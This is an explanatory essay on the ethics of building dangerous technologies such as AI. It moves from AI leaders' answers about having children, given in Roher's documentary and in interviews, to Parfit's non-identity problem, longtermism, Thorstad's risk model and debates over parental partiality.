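# Children, future generations and the building of dangerous technologies

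## Why are the builders of powerful technologies asked about their children?

A transformative technology is one that could change the conditions of human life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nuclear physics, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) have all produced candidates. Such a technology may cure diseases and create wealth, but it may also do irreversible harm. This gives its builders, the researchers, engineers, executives and funders whose work or decisions move it forward, an unusual responsibility. Journalists, colleagues and critics often tell builders to think of their children, or ask whether they do. This seemingly commonsense advice rests on disputed philosophical questions, including what people owe to those not yet born and how far parents may favour their own children over other people's.

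### The question in *The AI Doc*

Early in the interviews for his documentary about AI, the film-maker Daniel Roher asked people in the industry whether they would have a child today, given the state of AI. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, began work on the film in 2023, at around the time he and his wife Caroline learned that they were expecting their first child. Ostrovsky (2026) recounts in *'I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?'* that the subject had seemed almost impossible to fit into 90 minutes, and that the baby gave him a way to ground it. The film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Roher directed with Charlie Tyrell, opened in March 2026.

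Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's semi-secret research arm X, had already raised the subject in June 2023, when he advised people without children to put off having them because of AI (Das, 2023, *'Hold off from having kids because of AI,' warns former head of Google's secret projects*).

Roher's interviewees disagreed about whether to have a child now. Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review* calls their replies one of the most jarring signs of the gap between the alarmed and the hopeful. Many of those who fear that AI will kill everyone said no. The blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity, will not have a child while the world is on its present course, and that others wanted the AI problem dealt with first. None of them tried to talk anyone else out of having children. One technologist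 in the film, quoted in Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026), knows people working on AI risk who do not expect their children "to make it to high school". Nearly all the optimists told Roher that there had never been a better time to have a child, or to be one.

Most of the company leaders leaned towards yes on whether people should have children. Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said "I think it's a great time to have a kid" and expected to have another, according to Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have kids*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, found parenthood exciting and overwhelming. He did not worry about children growing up alongside AI, though he thought they would never match it in raw IQ. Lee, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, reports that Demis Hassabis,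 then chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke warmly of children and of having them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, was more guarded. According to Lee, he saw too much uncertainty to recommend anything and told people to do whatever they were already going to do, conceding that this answer was unsatisfying but the only one he had.

These replies are weak evidence of how large the danger is. A chief executive who said on camera that he would not have a child now would be condemning his own product, and Ostrovsky found that the executives spent most of their screen time on talking points. Altman had also already chosen to have a child. In *Movie Review*, a post on his blog, the computer scientist Aaronson mentions Roher congratulating Altman on the coming baby.

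A person's answer also depends on more than their forecast. thezvi takes the danger of extinction seriously and still sides with the optimists on this point, because he thinks children are better off with whatever time they get than never existing. Someone with the same forecast might say no because a baby would take time he wants to spend on making AI safer. People who say yes can also be worried about AI. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reported that Altman and Hassabis both backed Dario Amodei when he called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026.

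Roher's conclusion addresses citizens more than builders. Aaronson summarizes it roughly as advice to have children if you want them, but to press elected leaders to steer the technology, because the companies are in a race they cannot leave on their own. Roher remained anxious after the film's release. In October 2026 he said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

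### What people told Sam Altman

Roher asked how the technology should affect a decision about having children. Altman has been asked the reverse, how having a child affects the decisions of someone building the technology. His son was born in February 2025, and that June Emily Chang of Bloomberg TV asked him whether fatherhood had changed his view of building advanced AI. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) reports his answer. Many people had told him they were happy about the child because they expected fatherhood to improve the choices he makes on humanity's behalf. Altman answered that getting AI right had already mattered a great deal to him before his son was born, and that it still did.

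In the same interview he said that becoming a father had "totally rewired" all his priorities. The two remarks are compatible if fatherhood changed how he ranked work against family but not his aim of getting AI right. Outsiders can't check whether that is what happened. A builder who said he had cared less before his son was born would be admitting to years of carelessness, so one would expect him to claim that he had always cared, whether or not it was true.

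Altman gave a similar answer in a 2026 podcast, Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*. The host, Laurie Segall, told him that since his technology would run through every part of her son's life, "in a sense you're raising my son, too". According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her...*, Altman said that people often ask whether he now feels more responsibility not to destroy the world. "My highest order bit is to not destroy the world with AI," he said. The highest-order bit in a binary number is worth more than all the lower bits combined, so he was claiming that no other success could make up for that failure. He did not give his son as the reason for this priority.

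Much of what Altman says about children and AI concerns ordinary upbringing. Before the birth of his son, Dyos (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter than AI* that Altman expected human ability to keep its value, but not as raw intellectual horsepower. He predicted in Fortune (2025) that children born now would use AI naturally and look back on the present as prehistoric. He told Segall that his son would not use AI for a good while and should play in the dirt for now. He had also written nightly letters for his children to read when they were older, until his lawyers told him to stop. A father can keep a toddler away from a chatbot at home, but he can help protect him from a catastrophe that kills everyone only through what he does about the technology itself.

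### Three claims that the talk runs together

"You're having a kid, so you'll decide better" can mean several things, and they can be true or false independently of one another.

People who ask builders about their children may mean that having a child gives a builder a new reason to be careful. A father has duties to his son that he has to nobody else, so he may no longer be able to defend a gamble that he could have defended before his son was born. If so, an engineer with a daughter has a reason for caution that a colleague without children lacks, even though they work on the same machine.

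Or it may mean that the child makes the builder notice a reason she already had. On this reminder claim, the deaths of other children would have been just as terrible before the baby was born, and the baby only reminds the builder of that. A childless engineer has the same reasons as a parent but is more likely to overlook them. Anything else that made the danger vivid, such as a visit to the museum at Hiroshima, would work just as well.

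The trust claim is that a builder's children give colleagues, regulators or voters evidence that he will take care. This could be true even if parenthood never changed anybody, because people who are already patient and settled may be more likely to start families. It could also be false even if the new-reason claim is true, since people do not always act on the reasons they have.

Altman's well-wishers seem to have had some mixture of all this in mind, but he concedes little of it in his reply. If he already wanted to get it right before his son was born, then his son gave him neither the motive nor the reminder, and fatherhood has not improved how he makes decisions for humanity. The trust claim might still hold in a weaker form, as a guess about what sort of man has children, though his friends were predicting that fatherhood would change him. Whether any of the claims is true depends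 partly on what parents may rightly favour and partly on how they behave, and we can't settle either question from one man's account of himself.

Roher's question is instead a test of what a builder expects to happen, which is separate from how carefully the builder works. An optimistic engineer might have four children because she is sure that all will go well, and take reckless risks for the same reason.

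### Whose interests are at stake

"Think of your children" also leaves unclear whom the builder should have in mind. At least four groups are candidates:

- The builder and everyone else now alive. They would die in an extinction, but many of them, especially the old and the sick, also stand to lose if a useful technology comes late.
- The builder's living children. They have the same stake as everyone alive, usually with more years ahead of them, and they have a special claim on their parent.
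- The builder's remote descendants, who do not exist yet and may never exist. The family tie thins fast. A descendant ten generations on has 1,024 places in that row of her family tree, and the builder may fill only one of them.
- All future people, whoever their ancestors turn out to be. They could far outnumber the living, and the builder has no family tie to most of them.

Speakers shift from one group to another without saying so. Roher asks about his son, Segall about hers, and Altman's friends expected his love for his son to benefit all of humanity. The shift matters little when the danger is extinction, because a child survives only if humanity does, but it matters more for other harms. If AI took most people's jobs, a wealthy founder's son would be safe while most other children would not, so caring about his son would give the founder little reason to prevent the job losses.

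### Terms for weighing people and dangers

A person's moral weight is how much her interests count, compared with another person's, in deciding what to do. An official who considers one broken leg at home as bad as two abroad gives each foreigner half the weight of a compatriot. Partiality means giving some people more weight because of one's relation to them, as when a mother gives the last seat in a lifeboat to her own daughter rather than a stranger's.

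Future people raise a further difficulty because a builder's choices may affect who they are and whether they exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which here usually means people who already exist. If a couple decide against having a child who would have had a happy life, then on this view nobody has lost anything, leaving aside the couple's own feelings. On an impersonal view, an outcome's value depends on everyone who would live in it, whoever they turn out to be, so the happy life the child would have had counts in the comparison.

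The choice between the two views matters most for an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A virus that left everybody sterile would be an existential catastrophe, but a plague that killed a third of humanity would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

The probability of such an event depends on the period considered, so it can be expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per year of dying, or of humanity ending, given survival so far. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, a child born today has about an 83% chance of reaching 18, ignoring every other cause of death. The same arithmetic applies to the remark about high school. Parents who think a newborn is more likely than not to die before 14 are assuming a hazard of nearly 5% a year, or about 13% if the child is already nine.

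Those sums assume that someone knows the hazard. People face risk in the strict sense when they have well-founded probabilities. A life insurer, for example, can predict quite closely how many of its 40-year-old customers will die this year. Under deep uncertainty, as with a new kind of machine, nobody has such probabilities. When a reader asked Aaronson for his estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse, he answered that anything from about 10% to about 90% seemed defensible, depending on what one counts as apocalyptic and how large a part AI must play in it. For illustration, both figures can be treated as the chance of extinction by 2100, with a constant hazard over time. A child born in 2026 would then have about a 2.5% chance of dying in that extinction before turning 18 on the lower figure, and about a 43% chance on the higher one.

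## What do we owe to people who do not yet exist?

If a chemical that a builder developed poisons his living daughter, he has harmed her in the ordinary sense, because she is worse off than she would have been without it. But his choices may help determine whether his remote descendants exist at all, and it is hard to say that an act made someone worse off if she would never have lived without it.

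An act can harm people who are born long after it. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands. None of them was alive when he skipped the check, but Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born either way, so the technician made them worse off. Similarly, someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

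### The non-identity problem

Parfit then changes the case. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over that time but carries dangers for the further future. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a similar catastrophe kills and injures thousands. An argument that the community wronged nobody goes as follows:

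1. Who is born depends on when conception happens. Had your mother conceived a few months later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child.
2. A large policy changes when people conceive and whom they marry. Even the British miners' strike of 1974, which closed television down an hour early, altered the timing of thousands of conceptions.
3. The changes spread with each generation, until nobody alive after two centuries would have been born under the other policy.
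4. The victims' lives are worth living in spite of the catastrophe.
5. The Risky Policy was therefore not worse for them, since under the Safe Policy they would never have existed.
6. A choice is wrong only if it is worse for somebody, so the community did nothing wrong.

Few people can accept that conclusion, yet each step towards it looks plausible. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It arises even if we apply the person-affecting view to everyone who will ever live, because we still find nobody whom the Risky Policy made worse off.

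Transformative technologies raise the non-identity problem on a large scale because they affect who is born. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways had never been invented. But the problem matters only for harms that arrive after several generations, such as those from a leaking waste store or an inherited genetic change with late ill effects, because only then does the builder have no identifiable victim. If a machine built this year kills everyone in ten years, most of the dead will be people who are alive today, including the builder's own children, and they are victims in the ordinary sense.

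### What each answer costs

Parfit rejects the last step. He thinks it is bad if the people who live are worse off than other people who might have lived in their place, even when this is worse for no one. He supports this by comparing two medical programmes. Under either one, 1,000 fewer children a year would be born with the same handicap. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same child is born healthy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so a different, healthy child is born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He admits that some people he knows disagree, and that he has no familiar principle to persuade them with.

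Parfit's principle applies only when the same number of people would live either way. Extinction changes the number, so it calls for a broader impersonal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* shows that the candidates all have consequences that are hard to accept. If we add up everyone's wellbeing, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If we take the average instead, it is wrong to have a very happy child whenever existing people are even happier. Some philosophers count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above a critical level. They must sometimes prefer a population whose lives are worse than no life at all to one in which every life is worth living but falls below that level.

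Other philosophers argue that we can wrong people without making them worse off. Suppose an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. Smith is lucky, but the agent still violated his rights. Similarly, people born near a leaking dump might have a right against those who left it there. Parfit replied that someone who is glad to be alive may waive such a right, or that we may assume she waives it, as a surgeon assumes an unconscious patient's consent. The appeal to rights may also count too many acts as wrong. If a child has a right not to be born into slavery, then an enslaved couple with no hope of escape violate it by having a child, but few of us would condemn them.

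A variant of the rights-based view holds that the present generation wrongs future people by exploiting them. This fits the Risky Policy well, because the present generation enjoys a higher standard of living and leaves the danger to others. It fits less well when a generation wastes resources without benefiting. Appeals to the rights of future people can't explain what is bad about extinction, because people who never exist have no rights to violate.

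David Heyd and David Boonin accept that choices like the Risky Policy are not wrong. Boonin thinks our intuition that they are wrong misleads us because, in ordinary life, people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that many people who clearly distinguish being badly off from being made worse off still think such choices wrong. Heyd points out that a careless act often also harms people who would have existed anyway. For example, a man who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure his neighbour's child. That limits the harm a builder could permissibly cause over the next few decades, but it gives almost no protection to people two centuries away.

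The encyclopedia entry also describes a reply that its author, M. A. Roberts, has developed in her own work. Before anyone chooses a policy, any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, and that chance is about equally small under the safe policy and the risky one. If she does exist, she will be better off under the safe policy. Judged in advance, the risky policy is therefore worse for her after all. This reply works best for choices such as energy policy, where nobody can foresee which conceptions will result. It is weaker where a particular person could exist under only one of the options. For example, a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby now could not have had that same baby ten years later.

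Parfit's principle is easiest to accept for slow harms that leave the size of the population roughly unchanged. The physical damage and the suffering are the same in his two nuclear cases, and the change in who is conceived is a side effect that nobody intended or cares about. An engineer who learned of this effect while designing a waste store would have no good reason to use thinner steel.

### Happy lives, miserable lives and extinction

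Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life would be so miserable that it would be worse than no life at all. They also think a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by remaining childless. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry. It is hard to explain, because if a possible child's misery counts against creating her, it seems her happiness should count in favour.

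Roberts answers that a loss of wellbeing matters only if the person who suffers it exists at some time. The miserable child will exist and suffer, but a happy child who is never conceived does not miss anything. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this. It argues that when we avoid creating a miserable life, we do so for the sake of the person who would have lived it, even though that person never exists. In the same way, it argues, we can create happy lives for the sake of the people who would live them.

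How bad extinction is depends heavily on this dispute. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and thought the second many times worse. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If happy people who never come to exist count for nothing, the second war is only about 1% worse in lives lost, leaving aside how much its victims would have minded humanity ending. If they count fully, almost all of the loss is that later generations would never exist.

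The asymmetry also implies, more strangely, that it might be good if a virus painlessly sterilized everyone. Any long future will probably contain some miserable lives, and if those count against it while the happy lives count for nothing, the future gets worse the longer it lasts. Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid this by holding that happy lives offset miserable ones but still give us no reason to create them. They then have to explain why happiness matters in the first way but not the second.

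Killing everyone alive would be a monstrous wrong on any of these views. They differ on how much worse it would be than killing nearly everyone, and therefore on how large a benefit to the living could justify a small chance of killing everyone.

### Scheffler's reasons of attachment

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks this debate overlooks much of why people care about future generations. According to Greaves's review of his book, he objects to the broadly utilitarian account because it makes our reasons look like duties, usually motivated by sympathy. *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018) starts instead from what people already value and love.

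In earlier work, Scheffler imagined that everyone now alive would live out a normal lifespan but no more children would ever be born. He expected that many people would lose heart. A researcher, for example, might see little point in starting work on a disease that will take 80 years to cure. People have what he calls reasons of interest in the survival of humanity, because the point of much of what they do now depends on others coming after them. They also have reasons of love, since many people love humanity and want it to continue, and reasons of valuation, since valuing music or science includes wanting it to last, which requires people to carry it on. His reasons of reciprocity are that later people depend on us for their existence and circumstances, and we depend on them for the worth of many of our projects.

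This account avoids the non-identity problem because what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue" (quoted in Crocker 2021), and that chain continues whichever particular people are born. It also explains why extinction would be a calamity even if nobody is wronged by never being born, since extinction would destroy something living people care about. Crocker doubts only that the causal link must be familiar, and argues that we would care for the same reasons about successors who came after us in some quite unfamiliar way.

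Scheffler also makes a more ambitious claim, that in some ways the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. The philosopher Hiller calls the reasoning behind this claim fallacious. Scheffler's four kinds of reason don't need it, since a person can care a great deal about successors without ranking them above herself. A more serious limit is that the reasons depend on attachments. A founder who truly doesn't mind what happens after his death has few such attachments, so Scheffler would have to fall back on beneficence, to which he gives a smaller role. The reasons also don't grow in proportion to the number of future people, because the chain of generations continues whether there are one billion people a century or a hundred billion.

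### The argument for strong longtermism

Longtermists think that the numbers matter enormously. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics, describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. On the strong version, effects on the far future matter most. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue for it along these lines:

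1. The expected number of future people is vast. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, some 10¹⁴ people are still to come. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, the figure is 10⁴⁵. The largest scenarios dominate the average, so that even a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the galaxy adds at least 10³² lives.
2. A life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and we should value an option by its expected total of welfare. There is no pure time preference, which would count a benefit for less only because it comes later.
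3. People today can predictably improve the far future, for example by making extinction less likely or by influencing which of several lasting states the world settles into.
4. The best such efforts do far more expected good than the best work with near-term benefits. For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000.
5. So in the most important decisions, which include how to spend money and which career to choose, the best options are those that are best for the far future.
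6. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose one of the best options.

The fourth premise can seem easy to satisfy. If saving a life with bednets costs $4,000, $1 billion spent on them would save 250,000 people. If preventing extinction secured 10¹⁴ future lives, $1 billion spent on safety would only need to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 400 million to do as much good.

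Someone who denies that creating happy people is good will not accept that sum. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under several views in population ethics. It rests not only on the risk of extinction but also on the risk of a lasting bad regime, which would make life worse for whoever lived under it. But the non-identity problem then returns at the sixth premise, because shaping the far future changes who lives in it. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are plausible grounds for denying that any sound argument leads from the value of these interventions to a duty to pursue them.

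Charlotte Unruh objects more broadly that the duty to help others is limited and leaves us free to choose whom to help. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with the case of a man who could send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger by pressing a button already under his finger. He does not press it, because the rescue would do nothing for music, the cause to which he has committed himself. This is a good reply to Unruh, since nobody would excuse the man. It does not answer Mogensen, because the drowning stranger already exists and stands to lose his life.

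Even supporters disagree about how many decisions the argument covers. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and choice situations. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the argument may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A researcher deciding whether to join an AI company is making the kind of career choice Greaves and MacAskill have in mind, but it is less clear that the argument applies to her ordinary decisions once she works there.

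### Does a vast future give overriding weight?

The calculation with 10¹⁴ lives assumed that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for the whole long future. David Thorstad, who co-edited the 2025 collection, challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). For the sake of argument, he accepts his opponents' use of expected value and total welfare. His model extends work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as he acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

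Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let the hazard rate be constant, with a chance *r* of extinction in every century. An action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks as they were. Then:

- Value without the action: *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*
- Value with the action: *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)[1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*
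- Gain: *v*(*fr*)/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk means the action removes more danger but also shortens the future that survival would bring, in exact proportion. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it altogether gains only *v*, the value of one century.

Half a century of human life is still a great deal. Suppose a century contains 10 billion lives and the risk of extinction is 20%, which is Thorstad's figure for a pessimist and close to Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100. To match the bednets, $1 billion would have to lower this century's risk by 1 in 200,000. That reduction is 2,000 times as large as the one in the earlier calculation, but some safety work may well achieve it. On this model, preventing extinction competes with other good causes but does not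 automatically outweigh them.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth half of *v*. If instead the action cuts the risk by 10% in every future century, the gain is five-ninths of *v*. In both cases a more pessimistic view of the risk makes the action less valuable.

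The best reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Perhaps humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the danger will fall. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, and let a safe world afterwards be worth *S*. The gain becomes *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*, and the last term can be very large, because a low later risk makes *S* large. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%, Thorstad calculates these gains:

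| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The argument for overriding weight therefore works only if the danger soon falls to a very low level. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death over one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

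Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk many times over. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose. But consumption causes the danger in that model, whereas pessimists mostly fear the technology itself. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. Settlements on Mars would help against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague could follow people there. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period.

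These doubts show that the drop is uncertain, but not that it won't happen. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to a related model, notes that a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of lasting another million years. That yearly risk is roughly equal to the 1% a century in the table. Anyone sure that the risk will stay constant must be almost certain that no advanced civilization can last that long, and nobody has the evidence for that.

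Someone who is unsure should average over the possibilities, and the average favours the longtermist. If they give 1% credence to a danger that lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and 99% to constant risk, the 10% cut is worth about 1.7*v*, which is 17 times its value under constant risk alone. If the later risk were lower, the same 1% credence would add far more value. The case for overriding weight therefore depends on small credences in enormous futures, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may need its assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

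## May builders give their own children extra weight?

If Sam Altman's well-wishers meant that his son gave him a new reason for caution, their argument can be set out like this:

1. Parents have special reasons to protect their own children, over and above the reasons anyone has to protect a child.
2. A builder who moves a dangerous technology forward puts his own child at risk.
3. So a builder with children has a special reason for caution.

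The conclusion follows, but it is modest because a special reason can still be very small. If the technology might also help the child, the same love gives the parent a special reason to hurry.

### Why parents may favour their own

Nearly everyone accepts that parents may favour their children in some ways and must do so in others. A father may spend Saturday teaching his daughter to swim even if he could do more good at a food bank. If she is drowning, he may have to risk his life for her, though he need not do so for a stranger. Lange adds in *The Ethics of Partiality* that when a relative and a stranger both need help, the duty to the relative often comes first, even if the stranger's need is more urgent.

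The argument about builders needs more than a duty to help, because the builder would himself be endangering his child. Parfit thought that family ties make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one other. If that one person were your own child, you would have much stronger reasons not to divert the trolley, and the philosopher F. M. Kamm thinks doing so would be wrong.

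Philosophers disagree about where reasons to favour the people close to us come from. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified* illustrates the three main accounts with an example from Simon Keller. Your parents are in one burning house, two strangers are in the next, and you have time to reach only one house. Asked why you would save your parents, you would answer "because they are *my* parents" on the projects view, "because they are my *parents*" on the relationships view, and "because they are Mike and Jean" on the individuals view.

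Bernard Williams pioneered the projects view. He held that some commitments give a person's life its meaning and are part of who she is, so morality can't reasonably expect her to drop them whenever she could do more good elsewhere. This explains why parents may favour their children better than it explains why they must. A father who gives up on his daughter wrongs her, whereas giving up a project like playing the drums wrongs nobody. The relationships view can explain the difference, because on that view being someone's parent gives a person reasons whether or not he has made it his project. On the individuals view, the parent's reason is the child herself, and the relationship only explains why her value gives him a reason that others lack.

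Williams also discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if he first reflects that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to make him save her.

Impartialists reply that partiality still needs an impartial defence. Parents know their own children and are usually close at hand, so children probably do better when each has particular adults devoted to them than when everyone looks after all children equally. Peter Railton's version allows a husband to act from love without calculating, since people who love this way do more good overall. But this defence supports partiality only as far as partiality does good. According to Lange, Shelly Kagan goes further and denies that anyone may ever choose less than the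 impartial best.

Williams's example is of limited help to a builder because the man on the pier has seconds to act and two lives in front of him, while an executive deciding whether to release a dangerous system has months. Strangers whose lives depend on her decision may reasonably expect her to have the extra thought about whether it is permissible to favor her own children.

### Four builders

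Suppose two engineers work on a reactor that might poison a city. One has a daughter living there and the other has no children. The childless engineer lacks a parent's special reason for caution, but he clearly may not take a risk that his colleague must refuse. The reactor could kill a great many people, which already gives both of them a strong enough reason to refuse. The daughter could change what her parent should do only if the other considerations were almost evenly balanced.

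In another case, the builder's daughter has a fatal disease. Finishing a technology a year early would give the daughter a 50% chance of a cure, but the haste would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The builder has a special reason to rush, and some philosophers think such reasons can be quite strong. Lange notes that a person may sometimes be permitted to harm somebody to get her own child a badly needed benefit, when she would not be permitted to do the same for a stranger's child. But with 8 billion people alive, the extra risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The builder would have to value her daughter's life as much as the lives of about 1.6 million strangers before the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm.

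Other patients also belong in the calculation. If the same year's head start gave 2 million of them the same 50% chance, rushing would, in expectation, save more of the people now alive than it killed. That is an impartial argument for speed, which a childless builder could also make. The mother's love adds very little to this argument, though it may make her overestimate the chance of a cure.

The second premise is false for the wealthy founder whose product puts most people out of work but leaves his own son safe. If the son will inherit the shares, a father who thinks only of him has a reason to keep building the product. Whether he may act on it depends on how much parents may favour their own children. Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, ask which kinds of favouritism are needed for parents and children to enjoy what is distinctive about their relationship. Reading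 bedtime stories qualifies, even though it gives a child an advantage over others, but paying for an elite private school does not. By that standard, the founder can't use love for his son to excuse the damage to other families, since he could be just as close to his son without causing it. They accept that some bequests serve the relationship, and they don't settle what parents who already have more than their just share may do for their children.

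Finally, suppose the technology would kill everyone if it failed. The builder's daughter would die too, so the second premise is plainly true. But giving her extra weight hardly changes the total loss. Mogensen suggests that, according to common sense, a parent may weight her own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times more heavily than that of desperately poor children when she buys an expensive present instead of giving them the money. If a builder counts her daughter as 1,000 strangers, the loss of everyone alive becomes worse by about one part in 8 million. Counting future generations would make the daughter's share smaller still. The extra weight also applies to whatever the daughter would gain if the technology succeeded, so it does not consistently favour caution.

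Having a daughter may still change what the builder notices. Few people feel much difference between 8 million deaths and 8 billion, but a parent can imagine losing her own child. If that thought makes the builder recheck a calculation, the check was worth making whether or not she had a child.

The calculation is different for a builder who cares about almost nobody outside his family. His child might be most of what he sees as at stake, so becoming a father could make him much more careful about the risk of extinction.

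### Power over other people's children

We let parents favour their children with their own time and money, but not with powers they hold on behalf of others. A judge may not try her own son, and a surgeon with one liver to allocate may not reserve it for his daughter. A regulator who approves a technology clearly holds such a power. A researcher at a private company holds no public office, but his decisions may affect more strangers than most officials' decisions do. It would be odd if he were allowed to use that power to favour his family merely because nobody had elected or appointed him.

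This restriction still leaves room for private choices. An engineer may resign to look after a sick child even if her successor would do the job slightly worse. But she may not approve a dangerous release in the hope that it will cure him.

A public role may not rule out being *more* careful for a child's sake. An airline pilot whose daughter is on board does not wrong the other passengers by flying with extra care. But if she could have taken that care on every earlier flight without giving up much, she owed it to those passengers too. A builder who becomes more cautious after having a child should therefore ask whether his earlier standard was too low.

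People sometimes propose testing a risk by asking builders whether they would accept it for their own child. A builder who would not accept it has a good reason to stop, but being willing to accept it does not give a builder permission to go ahead. Parents can consent to a risky operation on their son because it is their job to look after his interests, but they can't consent for a neighbour's child. A father who would gladly accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for his family in return for a cure for cancer has shown that he is sincere, but his neighbours have not agreed to that risk.

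A rule against imposing any risk without consent would go too far, since it would forbid driving. Driving is acceptable partly because the risk of each trip is tiny, most people benefit, and drivers can insure themselves and compensate those they injure. A builder may be able to say that everyone will benefit from his technology too, but he can't promise compensation for extinction. A few builders would also be endangering billions of people who pose no comparable danger to them.

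The philosopher McKinnon argues that someone who creates or speeds up a mechanism that could cause extinction can wrong people even if extinction never happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* summarizes her view, such a person undermines human security, which lasts over time and which people need to live lives of value. This would give every parent a complaint against a reckless builder now, whether or not disaster follows. The argument leaves open how small a risk would be acceptable, and a builder might answer that his technology removes other threats to security.

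### Jonas's parent and statesman

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) gave parenthood a much larger place in ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology had given people power over the whole human future, whereas older ethical theories dealt mainly with contemporaries who could respond. He needed a duty that did not depend on reciprocity, and found it in the care of a newborn. *An ethic that looks to the future* explains that a baby can't bargain with its parents or repay them, yet its existence is an appeal for care.

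Jonas presents the parent and the statesman as the two leading examples of responsibility. Both look after the whole life of their dependants and must think about a future they will not control. The parent's dependants come to her by birth, while the statesman takes his on by seeking power. A builder resembles the statesman in this respect. Jonas asks him to treat everyone within reach of his power somewhat as a parent treats an infant. He does not ask him to give his own son extra weight, so a childless builder has exactly the same responsibility.

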